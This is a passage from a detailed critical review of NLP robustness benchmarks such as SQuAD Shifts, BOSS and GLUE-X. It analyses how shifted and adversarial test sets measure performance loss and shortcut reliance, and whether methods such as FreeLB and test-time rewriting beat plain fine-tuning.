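| BERT-large | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Average of all models | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

The new Wikipedia set works as a control because it shares its source with SQuAD. The small drop there reflects whatever changed when Miller and colleagues repeated the procedure. Human scores drop almost as much on this set as on Reddit and Amazon, which suggests that informal text barely affects them. BERT-large, however, scores about 10 points lower on Amazon than on the new Wikipedia set.

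This is good evidence that some splits overstate robustness. A researcher who tested SQuAD models only on newspaper articles would have found a small drop and might have concluded that a change of source hardly matters. On text from Reddit and Amazon, with the same kind of questions and annotators, the average model's drop is about four times as large.

Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets simply contain more questions of a difficult type. They calculated each model's F1 score on SQuAD for every type of answer t, such as a person or a number, and weighted these scores by the share q(t) of that type in the new set:

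predicted F1 = Σ_t q(t) F1(t)

In their example, a model scores 100 on one type and 75 on another. Its average is 87.5 if the two types are equally common, but falls to 82.5 if the harder type makes up 70% of the new set. For Reddit, this method predicts an average loss of only 2 to 3 points, while the actual loss was 14.0. A measure of how differently the question and the passage phrase the same content predicts a loss of 1.9 points. The kind of reasoning required explains almost none of the drop, so the cause of most of it is still unknown.

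Yuan and colleagues rejected SQuAD Shifts as the least challenging candidate because their T5-base model lost only 4.1 points on it. Their copy contains 29,753 questions, exactly the total for the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets, so the easy Wikipedia set can't have raised the score. BERT-large lost 8.5 points on average on the same three sets, although its SQuAD score is about the same as T5-base's.

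T5's pretraining on web pages may have helped, since BERT was pretrained mainly on books and Wikipedia. The average also hides differences between the sources. If T5-base lost nothing on newspaper articles, it would have lost about 6 points on each of the other two sets. Leaving out SQuAD Shifts made BOSS harder, but it also removed the test that best isolates the effect of new text.

### Tests that made models look too fragile

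Separately built datasets differ in much more than their text. Miller and colleagues note that the way people wrote the questions, the interface and the crowdworkers also differ, and that human performance differs by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. The T5-base model in BOSS loses 29.4 points on NewsQA. If the human difference is a fair guide, about a third of this loss doesn't show that the model transfers worse than a person would.

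Differences in labelling rules, such as those between SNLI and SICK, have the same effect.

Tests made from models' mistakes exaggerate the loss for another reason. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 ordinary questions, and each gets 100 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. On a test set of the 100 questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Both scores are far below the 90% that each model gets on the ordinary questions.

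The same problem affects ANLI. Its scores are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't show how much performance a model loses on an average new text. Since two thirds of the NLI papers in the BOSS survey used HANS or ANLI, anyone who read their results as typical losses would have underestimated the models' robustness.

### Which splits can still reveal a weakness

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked many of the older splits with newer models. They collected the training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022 and kept the training sets that at least four papers had used to study robustness, which left 101 splits. They then fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

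Gupta and colleagues considered an OOD split largely solved if at least one model scored over 90% on the source dataset and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted test set. Fourteen splits met this standard. Models trained on MNLI generalized well to its mismatched genres and to SNLI, but did poorly on DNLI, a set of sentence pairs from dialogues. They point out that GLUE-X includes the two easy sets but not DNLI.

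This supports the decision by Yuan and colleagues to leave out the mismatched genres as too similar, although they published no score for those genres. It is also evidence that GLUE-X makes NLI models look more robust than they are, although its third NLI set, SICK, probably has the opposite effect because it uses a different labelling rule.

The standard is lenient in that only one of the 19 models has to pass. A user with a different model may still see a large drop, though small models passed on most of the 14 splits. But the standard is also strict, since a split can't count as solved if no model reaches 90% on its source dataset, however small the drop. Gupta and colleagues call the status of such splits uncertain, because a drop could appear as models improve.

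Almost all the splits for paraphrase detection and for checking claims against evidence still produced larger drops. In reading comprehension, no model scored above 90 F1 on the source dataset and kept a similar score on the shifted one. The complaint that earlier pairs were too easy therefore holds for a minority of common splits, most clearly in sentiment and NLI.

Gupta and colleagues also took the models with at least 85% accuracy or F1 on the source dataset and looked up the best score on each challenge set, a test designed to be difficult. They list NewsQA among these sets. Some of the results are:

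| Test set | Best score | Drop from that model's ID score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews edited to change their sentiment | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| Breaking NLI, which tests simple relations between words | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| HANS, one of three parts | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP, question pairs with rearranged words | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |

They also list 98.9 as the best overall score on HANS, which must be a mistake, because the best scores on two of its three parts are only 71.2 and 70.3.

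Even purpose-built tests can become easy, as Breaking NLI and the edited film reviews did. The OOD accuracies below 44% all came from challenge sets, and Gupta and colleagues warn that these sets may not reflect ordinary changes such as a new genre.

A small drop on an ordinary split can also hide basic weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues tested 19 models that all scored above 89% on held-out question pairs from QQP. They gave the models 53 sets of simple test questions, each for a particular skill such as handling negation or recognizing synonyms. No model reached 95% on even half of these sets, and each model scored below 60% on 15% to 35% of them.

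### Whether a drop reveals shortcuts

If a model relies on a shortcut, its score should fall on a dataset where the shortcut fails. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested how well the usual shifted test sets for question answering detect such reliance.

They took five of the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and trained several others themselves. All the models had learned the task from SQuAD. They examined five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that appears near words from the question, or a name of the right type when the question asks "who".

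For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut solves and those that it doesn't, and measured how much the model's accuracy fell:

reliance = 100 × (accuracy where it works − accuracy where it fails) / accuracy where it works

A model with 90% accuracy where the shortcut works and 81% where it fails has a reliance of 10%.

Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models by their average reliance and again by their score on each shifted test set. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation:

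τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five models form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight of them, τ is 0.6. A high τ means the models with the best scores on the test set also rely least on shortcuts.

The table lists these values, with the original SQuAD questions for comparison. The last column gives RoBERTa-large's average reliance after training on each dataset. The paper reports two slightly different correlations for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead models.

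| Dataset | Correlation as a test set | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

SearchQA and Natural Questions predicted shortcut reliance less well than the ordinary ID score did. NewsQA had a fairly high correlation, but the model that scored best on NewsQA or Natural Questions could still rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

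BOSS selected test sets for difficulty, but these results show that difficult sets don't always expose shortcuts well. SearchQA is the hardest question-answering set in BOSS, yet it reveals little about the five shortcuts, while TriviaQA, which Yuan and colleagues rejected as too similar to SQuAD, reveals the most. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that SearchQA's unusual format, with markers between the sections of its passages, may dominate the score.

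The last column helps explain how a model can rely on shortcuts and still do well on new data. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the same shortcuts about five times as much as the SQuAD model did. The shortcuts must therefore work on many questions in those datasets too, so a model that uses them can score higher on the shifted test set.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The ID score and the reliance measure use the same SQuAD questions, which may raise the correlation between them. Questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons, so part of the measured reliance could be ordinary difficulty. The rankings cover few models and only known shortcuts. Small differences between the correlations mean little, but the gap between 0.75 for NewsQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions is harder to attribute to chance.

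### Typical loss, worst plausible loss and shortcuts

The older splits underestimated the typical loss on a new source in some cases and overestimated it in others. Splits within one kind of text, such as restaurant reviews or film reviews, overstated robustness for anyone planning to use a model on quite different text. Pairs of separately built question-answering datasets probably understated it, because differences in questions and annotation caused part of the drop.

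SQuAD Shifts gives the most reliable figures for question answering, with a loss of 2 to 12 points for BERT-large, but the typical loss still depends on the user's mix of texts. If 70% of a company's texts resemble newspaper articles and 30% resemble Amazon reviews, the expected loss for BERT-large is 0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 11.9, or about 5 points. Averaging the three new sources equally would give 8.5 points.

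Yuan and colleagues are largely right that ordinary ad hoc splits overstated robustness, if it is judged by the worst plausible loss in performance. In Hendrycks and colleagues' sentiment results, BERT-base never lost more than 4.4 points, but the T5-base model in BOSS lost 41 points from Amazon reviews to tweets. Some of that loss may come from a difference in what "neutral" means in the two datasets, but even half of it would be far more than the older pairs suggested. Sets such as ANLI understate robustness unless users are likely to try to fool the model, because ordinary users don't search for inputs on which it fails.

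The older splits were an unreliable measure of reliance on shortcuts, and they could err in either direction. If a shortcut works in both datasets, a model that relies on it can show only a small drop and look too robust, while a large drop can come from an unfamiliar format. Tests of MNLI-trained models on HANS targeted particular shortcuts directly, so a low score there is good evidence that a model uses them. Dividing the source dataset's own test questions by whether a known shortcut works, as Štefánik and colleagues did, takes less work and doesn't require a shifted test set.

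## Comparing robustness methods with plain fine-tuning

A robustness method is meant to reduce the loss on shifted test sets without using any data from the new source. Yuan and colleagues tested five such methods on BOSS and concluded that plain fine-tuning "remains a strong baseline". But three of the methods score too close to plain fine-tuning for the published results to show which is better, and the other two seem to have gone wrong during training on at least one task.

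The robustness methods come from three categories in an earlier survey. EDA and FreeLB change the training data, focal loss and label smoothing change the loss, and the ensemble builds in knowledge about shortcuts. Each category is represented by only one or two methods, so others might work better.

### How the five methods work

EDA (easy data augmentation) adds altered copies of the training texts. It replaces some words with synonyms, inserts synonyms at random places, swaps words and deletes words, and each copy keeps the original's label. Training on these copies is meant to make the model depend less on exact wording. This is fairly safe for long reviews, where losing one word rarely changes the sentiment. It is risky for NLI, where deleting "not" from "The man is not asleep" can turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction that is still labeled "entailment".

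FreeLB alters the numbers that represent the words instead of the words themselves. Let eᵢ be the embeddings of text i and δᵢ a small change to them. FreeLB looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss under the worst such change:

min_θ (1/n) Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(eᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that the label should still apply. To find a harmful δ, the algorithm starts with a small random change, calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves δ that way and shortens it if it is longer than ε. It repeats this K times. At each repetition, FreeLB also calculates how the weights should change, and it averages the K results into a single update. With K = 3, training takes about three times as much computation as plain fine-tuning.

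For a very simple model, the worst change is easy to calculate. Suppose the model multiplies a text's embedding (0.2, 0.1) by the weights (3, 4). The score is 1.0, which gives the correct label a probability of 73%. The most harmful change of length 0.1 is (−0.06, −0.08), in the direction opposite to the weights. It lowers the score to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, so the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.47. Training on the higher loss pushes the model toward a wider margin around each example.

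Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. If p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, the ordinary loss is −ln p and the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a loss of about 0.001 instead of 0.105, while one with p = 0.1 has a loss of 1.87 instead of 2.30. The hard example's loss is then almost 1,800 times the easy one's, up from 22 times. This could help against shortcuts, because examples that a shortcut can solve soon become easy and stop influencing training. But mislabelled examples also remain hard, so their share of the loss grows too.

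Label smoothing makes the model less certain. Instead of asking for 100% probability on the correct label, it takes away a share ε and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

loss = −(1 − ε) ln p_correct − (ε/K) Σ_k ln p_k

With ε = 0.1 and three labels, the ideal output is 93.3% for the correct label and 3.3% for each of the others. A model that is more confident than this has a higher loss. Since the most probable label usually stays the same, there is little reason to expect a large effect on accuracy.

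The ensemble method requires a second, deliberately limited model that can use only a known shortcut. For NLI, this could be a model that reads the hypothesis without the premise. During training, the main model's probability m_k for each label is multiplied by the limited model's probability b_k:

p_k = m_k b_k / Σ_j m_j b_j

Suppose the hypothesis contains "never" and the limited model assigns 80% to contradiction and 10% to each of the other two labels. If the main model assigns a third to each label, the combined probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%. When contradiction is correct, the loss is only 0.22, so the main model learns little from this pair. When neutral is correct, the loss is 2.30, and training pushes the main model to use evidence that outweighs the shortcut. At test time, the main model is used without the limited model.

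This method depends on a limited model that has learned the shortcut and little else. In sentiment analysis, a word like "terrible" is both an easy clue and good evidence of a review's sentiment. A limited model that has learned such words would leave the main model with only the unusual reviews to learn from.

### The BOSS results

The table gives the plain fine-tuning score on each shifted test set and the change, in points, from using each method. Yuan and colleagues considered EDA and the ensemble inapplicable to named entity recognition and question answering. The last row is the unweighted average of the changes.

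| Test set | Plain | EDA | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 47.38 | −0.99 | +0.56 | −1.18 | −0.07 | −5.55 |
| SemEval | 49.90 | −1.88 | −2.02 | +0.21 | −3.55 | +5.08 |
| SST | 75.16 | +0.66 | +1.50 | +1.60 | +1.03 | −11.80 |
| AdvCivil | 57.47 | 0.00 | +6.08 | +0.25 | +0.37 | −10.45 |
| Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 0.00 | −1.55 | −1.48 | −1.11 | −2.72 |
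| ToxiGen | 68.83 | 0.00 | −0.85 | −1.17 | −0.85 | −3.51 |
| ANLI | 36.19 | −1.69 | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.31 | −1.03 |
| ContractNLI | 37.06 | +9.19 | +3.88 | +2.20 | +2.30 | −19.27 |
| WANLI | 63.32 | −16.92 | +0.26 | 0.00 | −0.46 | −45.53 |
| CoNLL | 69.10 | – | −2.44 | −8.06 | −0.29 | – |
| E-NER | 48.01 | – | +2.83 | +2.48 | +0.03 | – |
| WNUT | 45.45 | – | +2.32 | +0.06 | +1.76 | – |
| AdvQA | 51.19 | – | −0.12 | −0.55 | −0.26 | – |
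| NewsQA | 63.77 | – | +1.26 | +0.19 | +0.20 | – |
| SearchQA | 37.47 | – | +2.10 | −1.44 | −2.96 | – |
| Average | | −1.29 | +0.92 | −0.44 | −0.24 | −10.53 |

FreeLB does best, beating plain fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 sets with practically no change in its average score on the source datasets. Label smoothing improves 7 sets and focal loss 8, but both score slightly lower than plain fine-tuning on average. Without CoNLL, focal loss would gain 0.11 on average.

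FreeLB gains most on AdvCivil, which is an adversarial set. Because FreeLB trains models to resist small disturbances such as typos, this gain is better evidence about adversarial robustness than about robustness to natural shifts. Without AdvCivil, FreeLB's average gain falls to 0.55 points.

FreeLB reaches 40.94% on ContractNLI, but always predicting the same label apparently scores about 46%, so the improvement from 37% to 41% could just mean that the model chose the common label more often. Without the two sets where it gains most, FreeLB's average gain is 0.29 points. Removing the two largest gains would lower any average, but there are reasons to treat these two separately.

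### Scores that look wrong

EDA's toxicity scores match those of plain fine-tuning to two decimal places on all four datasets. Civil Comments alone has 97,320 test items, so two separately trained models would almost never match this closely. Either someone copied the row or the augmentation was never switched on. EDA therefore has usable results only for sentiment and NLI.

The NLI results suggest that EDA's training failed. Accuracy on MNLI, the source dataset, fell from 89.40% to 65.57%. EDA's 9-point gain on ContractNLI is probably not real progress, because its score of 46.25% corresponds to 967 correct answers out of 2,091, one fewer than a model would seem to get by always predicting the same label. On sentiment, where altered words do less damage, EDA gained 0.7 points on Amazon and lost an average of 0.7 on the shifted sets.

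The ensemble scores 17.79% on both ContractNLI and WANLI. That score is possible on ContractNLI (372 of 2,091 correct), but WANLI has 5,000 test items, so its accuracy can only change in steps of 0.02 points and could be 17.78% or 17.80%, but not 17.79%. The WANLI figure is therefore almost certainly a copying error. Leaving it out reduces the ensemble's average loss from 10.5 to 6.2 points, which is still the worst result in the table.

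The ensemble also got only 50.72% on held-out reviews from Amazon, the source dataset, 40 points below plain fine-tuning. It had not learned the task, so its OOD scores provide little evidence about the idea behind the method. It may have failed because the limited model was too good at sentiment. The method needs a test with a suitable limited model before anyone rejects it.

It is unclear whether the plain fine-tuning scores come from T5-base or T5-large. This doesn't affect the comparison if every row used the same model, but if the plain scores came from T5-large and the others from T5-base, the robustness methods would be at a disadvantage.

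Yuan and colleagues repeat in the abstract of the conference version that the five methods bring no significant improvement. This is a fair summary for label smoothing and focal loss, but the published scores for EDA and the ensemble are too irregular to support a conclusion.

### Whether the gains exceed chance

FreeLB's average gain of 0.92 points is the mean of 15 differences with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the differences were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.3 points either way, so the true average could be zero. The real margin is probably wider, because one model produces all three scores for a task and the differences therefore aren't fully independent. Winning on 9 of 15 sets is also weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least nine times in 30% of cases.

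The paper's two sets of toxicity scores for plain fine-tuning give a rough idea of how much results vary when the method stays the same. FreeLB's largest gain, 6.1 points on AdvCivil, is smaller than the 6.8-point difference between the two plain fine-tuning scores on that dataset.

The choice of baseline even decides whether the other methods appear to work:

| Average change over 15 sets | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
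|---|---|---|---|
| With the first plain toxicity scores | +0.92 | −0.44 | −0.24 |
| With the second plain toxicity scores | +1.67 | +0.32 | +0.52 |

All three methods beat plain fine-tuning with the second set. The difference between the two sets, whatever its cause, is larger than the average effect of focal loss or label smoothing.

Yuan and colleagues also find that the methods tend to help or fail on the same datasets. For example, FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing all beat plain fine-tuning on SST but do worse than it on Implicit Hate. The three change performance in the same direction on 10 of the 15 datasets, which seems to suggest that some datasets respond to robustness methods in general.

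A shared baseline could produce most of this pattern. If the three methods made no difference, the four scores on a dataset would amount to four runs of the same method. The plain run would then come first or last half of the time, making the three methods all look worse or all look better. Chance alone should therefore produce agreement on seven or eight of the 15 sets. Implicit Hate fits this explanation well. The first plain score is 63.77, but the second is 62.29, which is within the three methods' range of 62.22 to 62.66, so the first plain run may have been lucky.

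More runs would settle the matter. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the true gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16 s²/d²

runs of each method. With s = 3 points, which is about what the two sets of toxicity scores imply, detecting a 5-point gain on one test set takes about six runs. Detecting a gain of 0.9 points takes nearly 180. Averages over many test sets vary less, so fewer runs would do, but a single run is not enough for effects of this size.

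### A larger model with plain fine-tuning

The same paper contains a comparison that puts FreeLB's gain in proportion. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of T5 on each full source dataset with the ordinary loss. Leaving out named entity recognition, for which T5 is poorly suited, the average changes from the smaller model are:

| Task | FreeLB | Larger T5, plain fine-tuning |
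|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Toxicity | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| NLI | +1.4 | +6.4 |
| Question answering | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Average of 12 sets | +0.9 | +2.8 |

The larger model gains about three times as much as FreeLB. Its clearest improvement is on ANLI, from 36.19% to 45.97%, which is well beyond the sampling uncertainty for a test set of 3,200 items. It does worse on SST, Implicit Hate and SearchQA, so using a larger model doesn't help on every dataset either.

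It is unresolved whether the baseline for this gain is T5-base or T5-large. The larger model has about 13 times as many parameters as T5-base but only four times as many as T5-large. Training with FreeLB at three repetitions takes about three times as much compute as plain fine-tuning but adds none when the model is used, while a larger model needs more compute for every text it classifies.

### Training the last layer first

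GLUE-X tests a different approach, which changes the order of training. A fine-tuned classifier consists of a pretrained model, which turns a text into features, and a new last layer, which turns the features into a label. In linear probing, researchers train only the last layer. In linear probing followed by fine-tuning, they train the last layer first and then all the weights.

This order is used because the last layer starts with random weights. Early in plain fine-tuning, its predictions are poor, and training changes the pretrained features to compensate. But training changes these features only where the source texts provide a signal, so the changed and unchanged features may no longer work together on other texts.

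A small model illustrates the damage. Its pretrained part reduces a text (x₁, x₂) to one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and its last layer multiplies that feature by v. The correct answer is always 2(x₁ + x₂). Every source text is (1, 0) and every shifted text is (0, 1), so the correct answer is 2 for both.

Linear probing finds v = 2 and is correct on both the source and shifted texts. Plain fine-tuning, starting from v = 0.5, changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With small steps, it ends at v = 1.29 and b₁ = 1.55. The other weight, b₂, stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in every source text. The model is now perfect on the source texts but outputs 1.29 instead of 2 on the shifted texts. If v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, there is no error to correct, so fine-tuning leaves the good features unchanged.

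According to Yang and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that plain fine-tuning of image models can do worse than linear probing under a large distribution shift. Yang and colleagues tested whether this holds for text by training RoBERTa-base on MNLI with plain fine-tuning, linear probing, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning. Linear probing alone had relatively low accuracy on both the source and the shifted test sets. The combined method did slightly better than plain fine-tuning.

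They suggest that fixed features are a disadvantage because language tasks are generally more complex. A narrower explanation is that NLI requires comparing two sentences, and a single new layer can't add that comparison if the pretrained features don't contain it. In the tiny model, the right features are already there. When they aren't, the last layer is still wrong after linear probing, and fine-tuning has to change the features anyway.

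A slight gain on one task with one model is little reason to recommend this method. NLI is also a demanding test of it. The method would have a better chance on sentiment analysis, where pretrained features probably contain more of what the last layer needs.

### Rewriting the texts at test time

All the methods so far require access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial service usually don't have. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) changes the classifier's input instead. A language model rewrites each test text four times, and the classifier labels the original and the four rewrites. For BERT, the final label is the one with the highest average probability across the five texts, and for T5 it is the most common answer.

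They compared two prompts for Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One was a request for an ordinary paraphrase. The other contained 16 unlabelled examples from the source dataset and an instruction to rewrite the text as if it were one of them. A tweet, for example, might be rewritten to resemble an Amazon review, the kind of text the classifier was trained on.

O'Brien and colleagues used the sentiment and toxicity datasets from BOSS, with the same source and test sets. They added a news task, in which the classifier learned topics from ordinary articles and then had to identify the topics of articles restyled as social media posts. The table shows average accuracy on the shifted sets. The last column shows the language model's accuracy when it classified the texts itself.

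| Classifier and task | No rewriting | Rewritten like the source | Paraphrased | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 52.05 | 57.17 | 55.24 | 50.63 |
| BERT, toxicity | 53.88 | 61.06 | 64.67 | 71.76 |
| BERT, news | 88.57 | 89.72 | 88.97 | 80.50 |
| T5-large, sentiment | 58.09 | 59.75 | 59.01 | 50.63 |
| T5-large, toxicity | 58.83 | 63.83 | 67.20 | 71.76 |
| T5-large, news | 88.99 | 90.30 | 89.98 | 80.50 |

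Rewriting inputs in the style of the source data raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points for BERT and 2.7 for T5, but most of the original drop remained. BERT's accuracy fell 38.3 points from Amazon reviews to the shifted sentiment sets, and rewriting recovered 5.1 of those points. On the source datasets, rewriting raised BERT's accuracy by 0.5 points on sentiment and 3.0 on toxicity but lowered it by 0.9 on news.

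The sentiment result is the most convincing, because BERT with rewriting beat both BERT alone and the language model alone. However, T5-large, a larger classifier, scored 58.09 without rewriting. That is about a point higher than BERT with rewriting, and T5-large doesn't need a 7-billion-parameter model to prepare its input.

On toxicity, the language model was more accurate than either classifier with rewriting, so using it to label texts directly would work better than using it to rewrite them. It is also unclear why rewriting helped. O'Brien and colleagues found that it benefited only the non-toxic examples. A paraphrase can turn a rude sentence into a polite one, so the classifier flags fewer texts. This corrects some false alarms, but it also raises accuracy on insults that Civil Comments labels toxic and Implicit Hate labels benign. Part of the improvement could therefore come from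 the difference in labelling rules. Comparing rewriting with a stricter threshold for the label "toxic" would show whether the rewrites do anything more than reduce the number of flags.

Simpler edits did not work as well. Inserting words lowered BERT's average by 0.3 points and substituting words lowered it by 0.5, in line with EDA's weak results on sentiment. Translating the text into German and back raised the average by 2.9 points, with most of the gain on toxicity. Rewriting a whole sentence changes its style but usually keeps its meaning, which word-level edits are more likely to damage.

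The rewriting also failed to help Falcon-7b, a language model that received the tasks in a prompt. Its average fell by 0.7 points, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely to help users of such models. Falcon is a poor test of this because it could barely do the tasks even on the source datasets, which left rewriting little to improve. It scored 17% there on toxicity, which has two labels, and 30% on news, which has four.

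Cost is the main obstacle in practice. O'Brien and colleagues reduced it by rewriting only texts on which BERT was uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

With two labels, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, and 99% and 1% give 0.06. If the entropy is below a threshold, BERT's original answer is kept. On sentiment, this meant rewriting 57% of the texts for a gain of 4.3 points, compared with 5.1 without the threshold. Gains also levelled off after about two rewrites per text. The method doesn't suit extractive question answering, because the answer has to be copied from the original passage.

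### What a fair comparison requires

The plain model should get as many tuning trials as the robustness method, for example with different learning rates and training lengths. FreeLB adds at least three hyperparameters (ε, K and the step size), and focal loss and label smoothing add one each. Trying more combinations of values makes a high score by chance more likely. Suppose ten combinations are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher reports the best of the ten scores, it will be about 1.5 points above the true average, which is a larger gain than FreeLB's.

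A well-tuned baseline can make a visible difference. O'Brien and colleagues' plainly fine-tuned T5-large averaged 58.09 on the three shifted sentiment sets. In the BOSS comparison, plain fine-tuning averaged 57.48 and the best method, focal loss, averaged 57.69. If the two teams used the same test items and models of the same size, O'Brien and colleagues' baseline beat all five methods in the BOSS comparison.

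Researchers also have to choose every method's settings on held-out source data. If they want a better guide, they can instead give up one shifted set, such as SST, and tune every method on it, including plain fine-tuning. Only SemEval and DynaSent then remain valid tests.

Each method also needs several training runs, and the baseline needs the same number. It helps to compare runs that differ as little as possible. Test-time rewriting makes this easier because the researcher can test the same trained classifier with and without it, so luck in training affects both scores.

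Computation is harder to equalize. If a method triples the computation needed for training, the comparison should include a plain model that uses the same amount for something else, such as longer training or more parameters. For rewriting, the obvious baselines are a larger classifier and the language model that does the rewriting.

The comparison by O'Brien and colleagues comes closer to meeting these conditions than any other on GLUE-X or BOSS data. They set the entropy threshold using only source labels, and repeated each test on shifted data four times with new rewrites, which changed average accuracy by at most about half a point. They used the same trained classifier for all four repetitions, but also trained BERT on five smaller portions of each source dataset and found gains there too. Test information may have leaked through the prompts, because they adjusted the wording until it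 performed best. If they measured that performance on the shifted test sets, the gains are somewhat too high.

By this standard, rewriting has a real but modest advantage for a small sentiment classifier that its user can't retrain. A user who can retrain has less reason to choose rewriting, since a larger model with plain fine-tuning did slightly better at a much lower cost per text. FreeLB is worth testing again over several runs, because it was the only method in BOSS with a positive average under both baselines, and its scores on the source datasets did not fall.

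## Checking whether adversarial tests can stand in for natural shifts

Adversarial tests are appealing substitutes for natural shifts because a builder can often make one from the source dataset, without finding or labelling texts from elsewhere. To replace a shifted test set, an adversarial test must predict how many points a model loses on texts from a new source, or at least rank models and methods in the same order as the shifted test set does.

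### Three kinds of test data

An adversarial attack edits an existing text so that a model gets it wrong while the original label still applies. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, define it as a search. For a text x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the model's loss the most:

δ* = argmax_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

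The adversarial score is the model's accuracy on the changed texts x + δ*. For language, the limit on the change can be a maximum number of swapped letters or replaced words. AdvGLUE applies this idea to GLUE tasks, using 14 attack methods followed by human checks. The later AdvGLUE++ extends it.

An adversarially collected dataset consists of new examples that people or models wrote or selected because a model got them wrong. ANLI contains three rounds of examples, each meant to fool NLI models. AdvQA, the BOSS name for AdversarialQA, combines several sets of questions, each written to fool a different model.

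In a natural shift, nobody consults a model. The texts differ because they come from another website, genre or period.

Contrast sets resemble adversarial attacks, but their small edits change the correct label, whereas attacks are meant to preserve it. Gupta and colleagues report that contrast sets still expose major weaknesses. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, loosely describe the edits in AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ as altering "semantic intent". If an edit does change the meaning, the original label may be wrong, and a model that answers correctly would then lose a point.

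Of the 15 shifted sets in BOSS, nine are natural shifts, three were collected adversarially, and one, AdvCivil, comes from an adversarial attack. ToxiGen and WANLI are harder to classify because machines generated much of their text and both have an adversarial element. The table groups them separately and gives the average drop of the plain fine-tuned models.

| Kind | Sets in BOSS | Average drop in points |
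|---|---|---|
| Attack on existing texts | AdvCivil | 29.7 |
| Adversarially collected | ANLI, DynaSent, AdvQA | 46.2 |
| Partly or wholly machine-generated | ToxiGen, WANLI | 22.2 |
| Natural shift | SST, SemEval, Implicit Hate, ContractNLI, CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT, NewsQA, SearchQA | 32.7 |
| All 15 | | 33.8 |

The natural shifts have a slightly larger average drop than the attack, but mainly because Yuan and colleagues kept the hardest ones. Adding back the natural candidates that they rejected gives a different picture:

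| Task | Adversarial set | Drop on it | Average drop on all natural candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | AdvCivil | 29.7 | 11.2 (five sets) |
| NLI | ANLI | 53.2 | 23.5 (four sets) |
| Question answering | AdvQA | 42.0 | 26.1 (six sets) |

The NLI average leaves out BioNLI because the dataset's creators altered many of its conclusions. The adversarial drop is 1.6 times the natural one in question answering and 2.6 times in toxicity detection. Because the ratio differs between tasks, a builder can't estimate the natural drop by dividing the adversarial one by a fixed number.

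### Why accuracy on AdvCivil falls as models improve

Yuan and colleagues added the typos and distracting sentences in AdvCivil to imitate people who try to get abuse past a filter. The 823 texts that remained after human checks average 71 words, compared with 51 in the Civil Comments test set, so the additions are substantial.

On most dataset pairs in BOSS, the OOD score rises with the ID score, at least once the ID score is high. AdvCivil is the exception. Yuan and colleagues plotted models of different sizes and stages of training, and the results fell along two straight lines that both slope downwards, meaning that models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil.

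They suggest that training makes models rely more on shortcuts. The attack keeps a comment's meaning but disrupts the patterns the shortcuts depend on, so a model that relies more on those patterns loses more performance.

Another possible cause is the way attacks select their texts. An attacker usually keeps the edits that fool some model M. With two labels, any other model is right on those texts exactly when it disagrees with M:

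accuracy = 1 − agreement with M

An untrained model might agree with M on half of them and score 50%. If training on the same data raises the agreement to 80%, accuracy falls to 20%. The description of AdvCivil doesn't name the attacked model or state whether only successful attacks were kept, so we can't tell how much this effect matters. The effect is compatible with the shortcut explanation, since a shared shortcut can lead two models to make the same mistakes.

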